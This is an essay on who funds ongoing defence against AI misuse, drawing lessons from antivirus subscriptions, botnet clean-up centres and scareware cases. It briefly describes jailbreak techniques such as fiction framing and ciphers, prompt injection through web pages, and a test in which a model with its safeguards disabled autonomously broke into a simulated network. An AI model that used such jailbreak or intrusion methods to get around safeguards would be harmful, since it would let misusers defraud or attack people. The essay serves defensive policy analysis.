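# Who pays for continuous defence against AI misuse: lessons from antivirus, anti-spam and vulnerability markets

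## Why defence against AI misuse is a running cost, and why it tends to be underpaid

AI misuse means people using an AI system to do harm, for instance to commit fraud, break into computers or work on weapons. Developers, the companies that train AI models and offer them to others, try to prevent it with safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and check who is opening an account. They also monitor use for signs of misuse and act on them, perhaps by closing an account.

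A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. It can be as simple as presenting the request as fiction, or as elaborate as writing it in a cipher that the model can read but the filter can't. Many jailbreaks work on only a handful of requests, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, and whoever has it can reuse or share it. Developers pay for red teaming to find jailbreaks before malicious users do. In red teaming, people (and increasingly other AI systems) attack the model with permission and report what worked.

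Somebody has to pay for defence against AI misuse every year. Computer security companies have faced the same problem for decades. Antivirus firms charged subscriptions, mail providers paid for spam filtering themselves, and software companies began to pay outsiders who reported flaws.

### The recurring bills

Developers pay for both staff and computing power to defend against misuse. A filter is often a smaller AI model that reads every exchange, harmless or not, so its cost rises with the number of customers rather than the number of attackers.

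False refusals also cost money, though no one is billed for them. If a toxicology student asks how a nerve agent acts on the body and the model declines to answer, the student doesn't get an explanation and the developer may lose a customer. Such refusals happen every day that the filter runs, and more often if the developer makes it stricter.

Investigation is expensive because misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, then in a million conversations it will flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. Investigators have to review roughly 110 harmless conversations for each real case. When they find a working jailbreak, somebody has to repair the safeguards, then check that old attacks still fail and that the repair has not caused new false refusals.

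Attackers read about a fix and try something else. Developers also have to reassess their defences for each new model, since it may be able to cause harm that its predecessor could not. OpenAI, for example, expanded its safeguard testing because it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, would reach the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale.

### The falling price of an attack

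On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in 2023 to research AI safety and security, published results from testing OpenAI's models on a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break into without human help. Earlier ranges had a weak path built in, but this one had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had taken five months to build, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed $429 and 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. In April, the institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish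 an easier, weakly defended range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So $168 is a rough price for what a misuser could get without the safeguards, not the price of robbing a real company with the public version, and it is a measure of how much now depends on those safeguards.

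On the institute's ranges, a test run of fixed length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the run succeeded, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A developer that tested its safeguards a year ago therefore tested them against much weaker attackers than it would face today.

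### Why the payer stops too early

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that systems are most prone to fail when the person guarding them is not the one who suffers. One of their examples is antivirus software around 2000. A rational owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his hard disk. But the typical virus of the time used his computer to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft, and he had much less reason to spend $20 on that. (British banks, which could mostly turn away customers who complained of card fraud, suffered more of it than American banks, which had to prove the customer wrong or pay.)

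The harm from AI misuse also falls mainly on people other than the developer. When a fraudster jailbreaks a model and uses it to empty a pensioner's account, the pensioner loses the money, while the developer loses some reputation if the story gets out and perhaps faces a lawsuit. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that private firms may rationally spend less on defence against cyberattacks than would be best for society.

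Free riding, which is benefiting from a defence that others pay for, makes the shortfall worse. If one developer pays for a year of red teaming, finds a universal jailbreak and publishes a fix, its competitors get the fix for free. Each developer therefore has some reason to wait for the others. How much damage the waiting does depends on how separate efforts combine, and Varian (2004) analysed three possibilities in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

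With *total effort*, safety depends on the sum of everyone's effort. Searching a program for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) works this way, because one tester may find what another missed. In Varian's model, each party weighs its own benefit from a working system against its own cost of effort, and the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Once it has done as much as it wants, more effort isn't worth the cost to anyone else. Adding more parties of the same kind doesn't change the total effort, but it raises the amount that would be best for the group.

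In the *weakest link* case, safety depends on the least effort anyone makes. Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, give the example of a careless programmer whose one mistake lets an attacker into the whole program. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of safety for everyone, and the others gain nothing by exceeding it. Varian finds that identical parties choose the level that is best for them jointly. The shortfall arises when some parties care less about safety or find defence more expensive.

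AI misuse resembles the weakest-link case whenever misusers can switch between models, provided the poorly guarded model is capable enough to be useful to them. Some models are easier to break than others, and a fraudster who fails with one developer's model can try another's. The careful developer's spending may then protect its own reputation more than it protects the public. Moore and Anderson also describe a variant, the weakest target, in which attackers harm only the party with the poorest defences, which gives that party a reason to improve them. The AI developer with the poorest safeguards has less reason to improve, because most of the harm falls on people who never chose its model or any other.

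In the *best shot* case, security depends only on the greatest single effort. Moore and Anderson's example is a good security architect; an AI counterpart would be one research team that invents and publishes a much better way to detect jailbreaks. As with total effort, one party pays and the rest benefit. The party that pays may be the one that gains most from safety, even if another could provide it more cheaply.

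Customers mostly cannot see which developer defends well. If they could, and would pay extra for it, they could correct some of this problem. Anderson and Moore borrow the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who offers the average of $1,500 will get a lemon, because no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers likewise have no reason to believe a vendor's claims about security, so they will not pay a premium for it, and the vendor has little reason to invest.

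Often the vendor does not know how strong its safeguards are either. If a year passes without anyone reporting a universal jailbreak, the safeguards may be strong, or nobody may have looked hard. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients, where the clients cannot observe what the firms spend on security. The firms try to signal their spending but still under-invest. In the model, a regulator can correct the shortfall by setting a minimum for spending or by shifting losses from clients to firms.

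### How much defence is worth buying

To call a defence underpaid one needs some idea of the right amount, and the right amount is not unlimited. The usual starting point is Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm with information to protect. Let *L* be the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one, and *v* the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S(z, v)*, and each further dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. The firm chooses *z* to maximise

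[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

and so it stops when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best *z* is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Later work extended the bound to every *S* whose logarithm is a convex function of *z*, as Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, recount. For other shapes the best spending can be higher.

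The simplest member of the first family is *S* = *v*/(1 + *αz*), where *α* measures how much protection a dollar buys. The best spending is then

*z* = (√(*αvL*) − 1)/*α*

which is at most 25% of the expected loss, and reaches 25% only when *αvL* = 4. The second family has a stranger property. Very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the firm does best to give up on it and spend on the middling cases.

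The bound is a share of the firm's *own* expected loss. A 2015 extension by Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues, summarised in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021), adds damage to outsiders. Once that damage reaches about 1.7 times the firm's own expected loss, the upper limit on what society would want the firm to spend exceeds the whole of that loss. A firm that considers only its own losses will never spend that much.

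The original Gordon-Loeb model also covers a single period, so it leaves out upkeep. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that the original model also cannot address when to invest. Krutilla and colleagues treat defence as a stock of software, equipment and skill that wears out at a steady rate and needs topping up, which fits safeguards better.

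An example in their form, with invented numbers, shows how upkeep and externality combine. Suppose misuse causes 100/(1 + *K*) million dollars of harm a year, where *K* is the stock of defence, so the harm is $100m with no defence. Each unit of stock costs $1m, and a share *d* of the stock goes stale each year, so keeping it level costs *dK* million dollars a year.

In the first case, *d* = 1, so the whole stock of defence goes stale within the year. The best stock for society minimises the sum of harm and upkeep, 100/(1 + *K*) + *K*, in millions of dollars. One more unit of defence costs $1m and reduces harm by about 100/(1 + *K*)² million dollars, so adding defence is worthwhile until 1 + *K* = 10. The best stock is therefore 9, at which society spends $9m and still suffers $10m of harm.

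Now suppose a payer who bears only 4% of the harm decides how much to spend. It minimises 4/(1 + *K*) + *K*, so it stops at *K* = 1, spending $1m while the public suffers $50m of harm. Judged by its own losses, the payer is not negligent. Its expected loss without defence was $4m, and it spent a quarter of that, the largest share that is ever optimal under Gordon and Loeb's formula for a curve of this shape.

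Free riding appears if 25 such payers together bear all of the harm. Under total effort, none of them has reason to add to the common stock once it reaches 1, whoever paid for it, so the group also ends up with *K* = 1 and $50m of harm. If they shared the upkeep evenly, each would bear about $2.04m a year in harm and spending. Pooling $9m could cut that to $0.76m each, but any one of them would do better still by staying out of the pool while the others paid.

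If defences last longer, with *d* = 0.25, the best stock is larger and the yearly bill smaller.

| Share going stale each year | Who decides | Stock *K* | Yearly harm ($m) | Yearly upkeep ($m) | Harm plus upkeep ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (*d* = 1) | Society | 9 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| All of it (*d* = 1) | Payer bearing 4% | 1 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| A quarter (*d* = 0.25) | Society | 19 | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 |
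| A quarter (*d* = 0.25) | Payer bearing 4% | 3 | 25 | 0.75 | 25.75 |

Longer-lasting defences help everyone, but harm under the 4% payer is still five times the best level in both cases. This is because 1 + *K* shrinks with the square root of the payer's share, and the square root of 0.04 is one fifth. Read from the bottom up, the table also roughly shows the effect of faster attackers. If attackers become skilled enough to move *d* from 0.25 to 1, society should pay nearly twice as much each year and will still suffer twice the harm.

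The upkeep column excludes the initial cost of building the stock. Including that cost makes little difference over a long horizon. With a discount rate of 5% a year, it lowers the best stock in the third row from 19 to about 17.

### An attacker who reacts

Real attackers look at the defences and decide whether an attack is worth the effort, but all these calculations leave that response out. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attempted attack fixed, and the worked example uses a fixed curve of harm.

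Ebel and Mitra put such an attacker into the model. Each attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, a success is worth *G*, and the attacker makes as many attempts as are profitable. If *s* is below 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*), or roughly *c*/*G* when that ratio is small, no attempt is profitable, so the attacks stop.

Above that threshold, an attacker may respond to stronger defences by trying more often. In one of their illustrations, the prize is worth ten attempts. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, the attacker makes about 1.9 attempts on average and gets in 93% of the time. If the defender cuts the chance to 24%, the attacker makes about 3.7 attempts and still gets in 63% of the time. The attacker gives up only when the chance falls below about 9.5%. Partial improvements therefore protect the defender less than they seem to. The defender's best level of spending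 is generally substantially higher than Gordon and Loeb's model predicts, and it can jump sharply when the starting vulnerability changes only a little.

Cheaper attempts raise the standard that a deterrent has to meet. Suppose the prize is $1m. If an attempt costs $10,000, a defender deters a rational attacker by pushing the chance of success per attempt below about 1%. If an attempt costs $168, the chance has to be below about 0.017%, or one in 6,000. This comparison is only an illustration, because the $168 comes from a test without active defenders and real attackers have other expenses. Varian finds a similar result in a simpler model. If defence costs less relative to the defender's stake than attack does relative to the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the comparison goes the other way, the defender has to put in as much effort as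 possible.

Defenders can also save money by waiting to be attacked. In a model by Böhme and Moore, which Moore and Anderson describe, the defender does not know which of many weak points is cheapest to attack. It can then be rational to protect little at first, let the attacker reveal the weak point, and fix that. Developers repair many jailbreaks this way. Waiting is sensible when the defender suffers the first attack, but when someone else does, the developer saves money at the victim's expense.

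Several other limitations matter for AI. The stock of defence in the worked example loses value gradually, whereas a single universal jailbreak can make a large part of a developer's safeguards worthless in a day. The example has only one stock of defence, but a misuser may be able to choose among several developers. It also leaves out false refusals, which would raise the cost of each unit of defence and lower the best *K*. Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not intended for public assets or potentially catastrophic losses, because a decision-maker facing ruin will not weigh only averages. The 37% bound may be a fair guide for a firm worried about a stolen customer list, but it does not limit how much is worth spending to prevent misuse aimed at weapons.

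## Antivirus subscriptions: users pay every year

Antivirus software searches a computer for malicious programs, or malware, and removes them. Since the late 1980s, users have mostly paid for it themselves, at first once per copy and later once a year. The yearly fee reliably funded defence against attackers who keep changing their methods. But subscribers pay to protect themselves, and an infected computer often does more damage to strangers than to its owner.

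### From shareware to a yearly fee

John McAfee, an American programmer, let individuals use his VirusScan program for free and required only companies to buy a licence. By 1989 the licences brought in enough for him to work on the program full time. A site licence covered every machine in an office, so one could be worth hundreds of sales to individuals.

Much of what individuals could download was shareware. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), which reprints a survey from September 1996, describes shareware as software that people may use for a certain time, and adds that the industry used the word differently. In the introduction, Martin (2015) recalls that the survey found more products that were "almost free", or free for a while, than really free ones.

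All of these products went out of date quickly. CRN's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front* explains that antivirus programs recognised a virus by its signature, a piece of code unique to it. To make a signature, a laboratory needs a sample of the virus, perhaps from a customer with an infected machine or from another laboratory. An analyst runs the sample on an isolated computer to see what it does, reads its code, and picks out a string of bytes that appears in every copy of the virus but in no legitimate program. The laboratory checks the string against a large collection of clean files, because a signature that matched part of Windows could disable customers' computers. Then it sends the signature to every customer as an update.

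Virus writers made this harder in the early 1990s by releasing polymorphic viruses, which changed their own code from one generation to the next so that no simple string matched all the copies. According to CRN, this briefly gave virus writers a slight edge. Antivirus firms had to write programs that could detect the disguised viruses, for example by running a suspicious file inside a simulated computer until the virus unpacked itself.

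An antivirus firm had to pay its laboratory's analysts every month, however many copies it sold, while sending a finished signature to one more customer cost almost nothing. A subscription suits these costs better than a one-time sale. Suppose the laboratory costs $10m a year and the firm sells copies for $40 each, with updates included for good. While the market is growing, the firm sells 500,000 copies a year and takes in $20m. Once most people who want antivirus have it, sales fall to 200,000 copies a year, or $8m, which no longer covers the laboratory, although all the earlier buyers still need updates.

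Suppose the firm instead charges $20 a year, gains 200,000 new customers a year, and 70% of subscribers renew each time. The number of subscribers settles at 200,000/0.3, or about 667,000, and they pay $13.3m a year. The average customer stays for a little over three years and pays $67 in total.

The large vendors took some time to adopt subscriptions. For years they sold a new version annually and charged separately for fresh signatures. They priced the two so that customers had a strong reason to buy the new version instead of renewing, as eWeek's *Only Suckers Renew* complained. Computer Associates, for instance, charged $19.95 for a renewal and $29.95 for the new product. Symantec, the maker of Norton, moved to a single subscription for software and signatures with its 2006 products, and McAfee did much the same. McAfee.com was already selling subscriptions over the web in about 2000.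 InternetNews' *Mcafee.Com Sets Subscriber Milestone* quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who thought this unusual, since few companies had built a business on paid subscriptions when so much on the internet was free.

Symantec and McAfee kept their prices close to each other, and the move to yearly payment raised what customers paid. InternetNews' *Thanks, Russia* lists 2008 products from two smaller rivals, Trend Micro and CA, at $49.95 to $69.99 for a one-year licence covering three PCs.

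Vendors found many of their subscribers through PC makers, which shipped new computers with a trial copy already installed. When the trial ran out, the owner could pay or go without updates. Subscriptions then renewed automatically, and the vendor charged the customer's saved card each year until the customer cancelled. In the example above, raising the renewal rate from 70% to 85% doubles the number of subscribers with no increase in new sales. The vendor earns as much from subscribers who have forgotten they have the product as from those who want it.

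### Infected computers that nobody paid to clean

After an antivirus trial expired, the computer still worked, and the program might keep running with old signatures that missed new malware. Clayton (2011), in *Might Governments Clean-up Malware?*, adds that malware often blocks antivirus updates, so even a paying user could have a false sense of security.

Malware of this period usually added the computer to a botnet, a network of infected machines that a criminal controls remotely and uses to send spam or attack websites. The owner might hardly notice and, like the man in Anderson and Moore's example, had little reason to pay to have the malware removed.

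Only the internet provider could easily find the owner of an infected computer, because outsiders saw just the numerical address an attack came from, while the provider knew which customer was using it. But providers competed on price and had little to gain from calling customers about malware. Clayton cites an estimate that one support call cost $50, against a yearly profit of about $60 per customer. In Germany, Kraft (2010), presenting for the provider 1&1, listed providers' objections, including the question of why they should be responsible when banks would benefit more from clean computers.

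Users often dealt with infections themselves. Clayton cites a 2006 survey of 2,000 American households in which 39% had had a virus problem in the previous two years. Of those, 34% had wiped their hard drives and 8% had bought a new computer, which would normally come with another copy of antivirus software.

### Public money for clean-up

Japan opened its Cyber Clean Center in December 2006. Two ministries sat on its steering committee, according to APWG (2013), an industry group that fights online crime. The centre detected infected computers and told their internet providers, which wrote to the customers, directing them to a website with a free removal tool. Krebs (2010), an American security journalist, reported that 76 providers serving 90% of Japan's internet users took part voluntarily. The centre's staff told him that it had helped more than a million customers by November 2009. About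 40% of the people who received a notice visited the site, and about 30% downloaded the tool.

The programme cost 3,640 million yen over five years (roughly $35m at the exchange rates of the time), according to an evaluation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2011), *平成 23 年度事後事業評価書*. Yearly spending fell from 884 million yen in fiscal 2007 to 546 million in fiscal 2010. If the centre's own count is right, it spent at most about 3,000 yen ($30) on each customer it helped.

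Germany's centre, botfrei.de, started work in September 2010 under eco, the association of the German internet industry. The government offered up to €2m to start it, and eco had spent €1.5m by about May 2012, according to Kraft's *The German Anti-Botnet Advisory Center*. By then 382,493 users had received a notice, so eco had spent about €4 per user. The full cost was higher, because internet providers notified the users and antivirus firms supplied the cleaning programs. Users downloaded and activated those programs 1.39 million times, and under 2% of the people notified needed help by telephone or email. One of the programs scanned 17,804 computers in March 2012 and found malware on 39% of them.

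Federal funding ended in 2013. The association kept the service going at its own expense and handed it to the software company eyeo in 2018, according to eco's *botfrei.de Will Move Ahead with New Partner* (2018). The service originally aimed to get Germany out of the ten countries with the most computers involved in online crime, which eco says took only two years.

A country's place in a ranking is weak evidence because it also depends on what happens in other countries. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses a better test, based on the Conficker worm. Conficker appeared in November 2008, and its makers used it to sell fake antivirus software. It built one of the largest botnets ever seen. Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions, and defenders took control of those addresses and logged every machine that connected. The makers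 soon abandoned the botnet, so from then on the logs mostly showed how fast people were cleaning or replacing their computers.

Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker infections in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. National clean-up centres had no visible effect on how fast infections grew, how high they peaked or how fast they declined. In the median country the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. In many countries it fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the systems Conficker infected, so the owners of infected machines were slower than average to replace them. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

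The test may be somewhat unfair to the centres. Staff at eco said that much of the German response to Conficker came before botfrei.de opened, and providers may have ignored a botnet that nobody controlled any more. Ignoring it would probably have been a mistake, because about 15% of the addresses that the researchers saw in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs.

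*Cybersecurity via Intermediaries* (Asghari, 2016) compared 262 internet providers over five years and found a more favourable result, with lower infection rates among providers in countries with a centre. Its coefficients imply about 18% fewer Conficker infections and 24% fewer machines sending spam, other things being equal. This is a correlation, and countries that open such centres may also look after their computers better in other ways. Unlicensed software had a much larger association with infections. An extra ten percentage points of unlicensed software in a country went with over 50% more infections on both measures, partly because people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the copy.

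Public money reduced the cost of clean-up, but owners of infected computers still had to read the warning and run the free tool. According to eco, most German users ignored their providers' warnings about malware from Avalanche, a later botnet.

Clayton had proposed a subsidy under which a technician would clean the computer, the owner would pay a modest charge and the government would pay the rest. He expected firms to bid low for the contract because each visit was a chance to sell something. In his model the lowest price a firm could accept from the government for each clean-up is

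(1 − *n*) × (*C* − *e* − *vV*) − *nN* − *fF*

Here *C* is the cost of cleaning a computer and *e* is what the owner pays. A share *n* of owners buy a new computer instead, at a profit of *N* to the firm, and a share *v* of the rest buy antivirus software, at a profit of *V*. The last term, *fF*, is the profit expected from later sales. Clayton set *C* at $70 and *e* at $30, and assumed that half of the customers would buy antivirus at a profit of $42. He calculated a price of $11.05, although the inputs he states give $9.05. If one computer in 200 needed the service each month, the $11.05 price would cost taxpayers about 66 cents per computer a year, less than the 92 cents per person he gives for adding fluoride to drinking water.

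Antivirus sales alone take $19.95 off the price, so the public scheme would have been cheap only because it also sold private subscriptions. Clayton also assumed that half of infected computers would go through the scheme, which is optimistic given that only 30% of those notified in Japan downloaded a free tool.

Japan still pays for this kind of work, which now covers routers, cameras and other household devices. The NOTICE programme looks for devices that criminals could take over and warns their owners. The budget line that includes it rose from 1.2 billion to 1.58 billion yen, according to the communications ministry's *サイバーセキュリティの確保*. In July 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) reported that attacks routed through such devices accounted for about 3 billion yen of online banking fraud in 2024. Banks and their customers bear these losses, while the router's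 owner may never learn of the attack.

### Free antivirus and what paid for it

By 2015 Avast, Avira, AVG and several other firms were giving away a basic product, as Martin notes. The free versions reached many people who would never have subscribed, and they cost the firms little because the signatures had already been made for paying customers. Free users also see advertisements for the paid version. If 3% of them upgrade at $50 a year, each free user brings in an average of $1.50 a year, which can be enough to justify the free product when each extra user costs a few cents.

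Avast also made money by selling data about its users' browsing. Antivirus software has to monitor what a computer downloads and which sites it visits, and that record is valuable to advertisers. In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Avast would pay $16.5m to settle charges over the sales. The FTC alleged that Avast had collected browsing histories through its antivirus software and browser extensions, kept them indefinitely, and sold them to more than 100 other companies through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. It also alleged that Avast did this without adequate notice or consent, while telling users that the software would protect their privacy by blocking tracking.

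Avast had also promised to share data only in aggregate and anonymous form, but some of Jumpshot's contracts showed that buyers meant to link the data back to individuals, according to the FTC. Jumpshot's 2017 contract with the advertising group Omnicom gave Omnicom every link clicked by half of the users in six countries for about $2m a year, The Record reported from the complaint. The final order made Avast delete data and barred it from selling browsing data for advertising.

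Free antivirus thus protected more people, but it gave the firm a second set of customers whose interests conflicted with the users'. Anyone who offered free monitoring of AI use would face the same temptation. The monitor would have to read people's conversations, which can reveal much more than a list of websites.

Microsoft could pay for antivirus without subscribers or advertisers, because Windows licences brought in money whether or not their owners cared about security. It also had a reason to pay, since malware hurt the reputation of Windows. MIT Technology Review's *Is Microsoft's AntiVirus Strategy Secure?* quotes the business scholar Michael Cusumano, who thought Microsoft had little choice but to enter the market, and raises the question of what would happen to Symantec and McAfee if it did so in earnest. Microsoft first sold an antivirus subscription in 2006, replaced it with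 a free download in 2009, and built antivirus into Windows 8 in 2012.

Microsoft was already sending out a removal tool for the most widespread malware with its monthly Windows updates. These measures needed no decision from the user, whereas the clean-up centres had struggled to get users to act. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and unattended clean-up were among the strongest tools available, and that Microsoft should deliver them to unlicensed copies too. A vendor that considers only its paying customers has no reason to protect people using pirated copies, but everyone else on the internet has a reason to want them protected.

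The paid business survived. Gen (2026), which owns Norton and Avast, reported revenue of more than $5bn for the year to 3 April 2026, and its chief executive called the results the strongest in a decade. It had 79 million paid customers, up from 68 million a year earlier, according to the finance site Barchart. Much of the growth came from outside antivirus. Gen also owns LifeLock, which sells identity protection, and MoneyLion, which sells financial services. Zacks' *Gen Digital Q4 Earnings Surpass Expectations, Revenues Rise Y/Y* reports that these and similar products brought in $446m of Gen's $1.28bn revenue in the last quarter. Revenue from the security segment grew by only 3% over the year after adjusting for acquisitions.

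That segment had a margin of 61%, so at most 39 cents of each dollar customers paid for security went on providing it, including marketing. People will evidently pay for protection every year even when their computer comes with a free version, but most of what they pay does not fund research.

### Who would subscribe to protection against AI misuse

Antivirus keeps attackers out of the customer's machine. In AI misuse, the attacker is a customer, and most of his victims have no part in the transaction. If safeguards were an optional extra at $50 a year, a fraudster would decline them. An honest user who bought them would only be preventing himself from doing things he never intended to do, such as writing phishing emails.

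Charging honest users a yearly fee to fund restraints on everyone else would work better in principle, but users could free ride, and each subscriber's share of the benefit would be far smaller than the 4% in the earlier example.

Some users have their own reasons to pay. People who let an AI agent read their email and spend their money can lose both if hidden instructions on a web page take over the agent. They are in much the same position as PC owners in the 1990s, and Gen already presents itself to investors as a provider of trust for AI agents. But protecting users' own AI systems from attack does little to stop someone else from misusing a model.

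Companies that build a model into their own products resemble antivirus customers more closely. If a customer jailbreaks a shop's chatbot and publishes the results, the shop is embarrassed and may be sued, so it may well pay for filters and red teaming, as offices once paid McAfee. Banks lose money to fraud and would gain from better safeguards on every model, but a bank will usually get more for its money by checking its own payments. None of these buyers has much private reason to pay for safeguards that stop people from using models to develop weapons.

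Unlike antivirus firms, developers that run a model on their own servers can change the safeguards for all users at once, including those who pay nothing, so no one loses protection when a trial expires. They can cover the cost from ordinary subscriptions, much as Microsoft covers antivirus from the price of Windows. The developer then decides how much to spend, although it bears only a small part of the harm from misuse.

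Models that anyone can download are more like a PC whose antivirus subscription has lapsed. The developer cannot update a copy that runs on someone else's computer, and the person running it can remove its safeguards. The owner of an infected PC usually wanted it clean but had not got round to it. Someone misusing a private copy of a model does not want the safeguards, so a cheaper subscription or a free repair service would not change their mind.

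## Selling protection by fear to buyers who cannot judge it

An antivirus subscriber knows what the product costs but can hardly tell how well it works. A year without an infection proves little, and if a virus does get through, a rival product might have missed it too.

Anderson and Moore used Akerlof's used-car market to explain why buyers who cannot recognise a good product will not pay extra for it. But buyers will pay more for any product if they think the danger is greater. Suppose a computer owner believes he has a 2% chance of losing $1,000 to a virus this year and assumes that antivirus software stops half of all attacks. He should be willing to pay up to $10 for it. If one vendor improves its product until it stops 90% of attacks, the product is worth $18 to him, but he can't check this and still offers $10. If another vendor persuades him that the chance of an attack is 10%, he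 will pay $50, whether the product is good or bad.

A vendor may therefore earn more by publicising the threat than by improving the product. Its rivals also gain from the publicity, but the largest vendor makes most of the extra sales and so has the most reason to publicise the threat.

### The Michelangelo scare

The Michelangelo virus waited on a PC until 6 March, then destroyed data on the hard disk. In early February 1992 John McAfee claimed it might hit more than five million PCs, according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*, although his estimate seems to have fallen to one million by 2 March. He also called it the third most common virus, as Cluley recalls in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*.

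When the day came, only a few thousand computers had the virus, according to Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later*, so the highest forecast was roughly a thousand times too high. Rutstein, whom the press also quoted widely, says in American Journalism Review's *The Little Virus That Didn't* that he gave reporters a much better forecast early on, telling them to expect no more than 10,000 infected computers worldwide.

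Some owners must have acted on the forecast and removed the Michelangelo virus in time, which reduced the damage. But this can't explain much of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, because researchers later found that other viruses were far more common, according to Trend Micro.

Antivirus firms gained the most. IBM reported that shops sold out of antivirus products. McAfee's company had sold more than 7 million copies of VirusScan and expected revenue of over $20m that year, but many newspaper articles mentioned this only in passing or not at all, according to American Journalism Review. His competitors gained too, and some of them helped to spread the alarm. A product manager at Central Point Software gave the same figure of five million. Symantec ran a full-page advertisement about the virus and gave away a program that detected and removed only Michelangelo.

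McAfee denied that he or other vendors had hyped the threat to sell software. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo* quotes a different account of the forecast's origin from Aryeh Goretsky, who worked with McAfee at the time. Goretsky recalls that when a reporter asked how many computers had the virus, McAfee replied that it could be 5,000 or five million, and that nobody had the data to know. If Goretsky is right, McAfee answered honestly and the press used only the top of the range, though the firms would have profited just the same.

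### False alarms, one computer at a time

A forecast about millions of computers frightens only some of the people who hear it. Telling a customer that his own computer has a virus is more likely to frighten him.

Innovative Marketing, a company registered in Belize and run from Ukraine, placed website advertisements that pretended to scan visitors' computers and find malware, then offered to sell them a program to remove it for $40 to $60, according to Infopackets' *Scareware Scammer Hit With $163 Million Fine*. The trade calls such programs scareware. The advertisements also pretended to find illegal pornography, according to the FTC's *Operator of Deceptive Scareware Scheme Will Pay More Than $8 Million* (2011). This may have made some victims reluctant to ask for a second opinion. The FTC alleged that the scheme tricked more than a million people into buying products with names such as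 Winfixer and Antivirus XP.

A US court halted the scheme in December 2008 at the FTC's request. One defendant settled for more than $8m, to go towards refunds. In 2012 the court ordered the last defendant, Kristy Ross, to pay more than $163m, and an appeals court upheld the judgment, according to the FTC. If the $163m roughly matches what buyers paid, the scheme made between 2.7 and 4.1 million sales at those prices.

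Office Depot, an established retailer, sold repairs in a similar way. From 2009 to November 2016 it offered customers a free check-up with PC Health Check, a program from the technical support company Support.com. The check-up began by asking whether the computer had any of four problems, such as running slowly or crashing. Manatt's *Tech Scam Costs Office Depot, Software Company $35M* explains that, according to the FTC's allegations, a yes to even one question made the program report symptoms of malware, whatever the scan found. The shop then offered to sell a repair. People who accept a free check-up often have a slow computer, so many of them would have answered yes and received the result that led to a sale.

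In 2012 an employee of OfficeMax, which used the same program, wrote to head office that "I cannot justify lying to a customer" (*Office Depot and tech support firm will pay $35 million*, 2019). Notebookcheck reported that Support.com and AOL agreed in 2013 to pay $8.5m over similar scans. Yet Office Depot kept using the program until a Seattle television station reported in late 2016 that its shops were finding malware on brand-new computers. In 2019 Office Depot agreed to pay $25m and Support.com $10m, which the FTC planned to use for refunds. The Miami Herald reported that neither company admitted nor denied the allegations.

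The television station succeeded because it already knew the right answer, while ordinary customers had come in to find out what was wrong. The FTC also had a specific statement about a specific computer to disprove. A regulator would find it much harder to prosecute a forecast like the one about Michelangelo, because nobody can check it beforehand and the forecaster can say afterwards that he only gave a range.

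### Surveys that multiply one answer by 40,000

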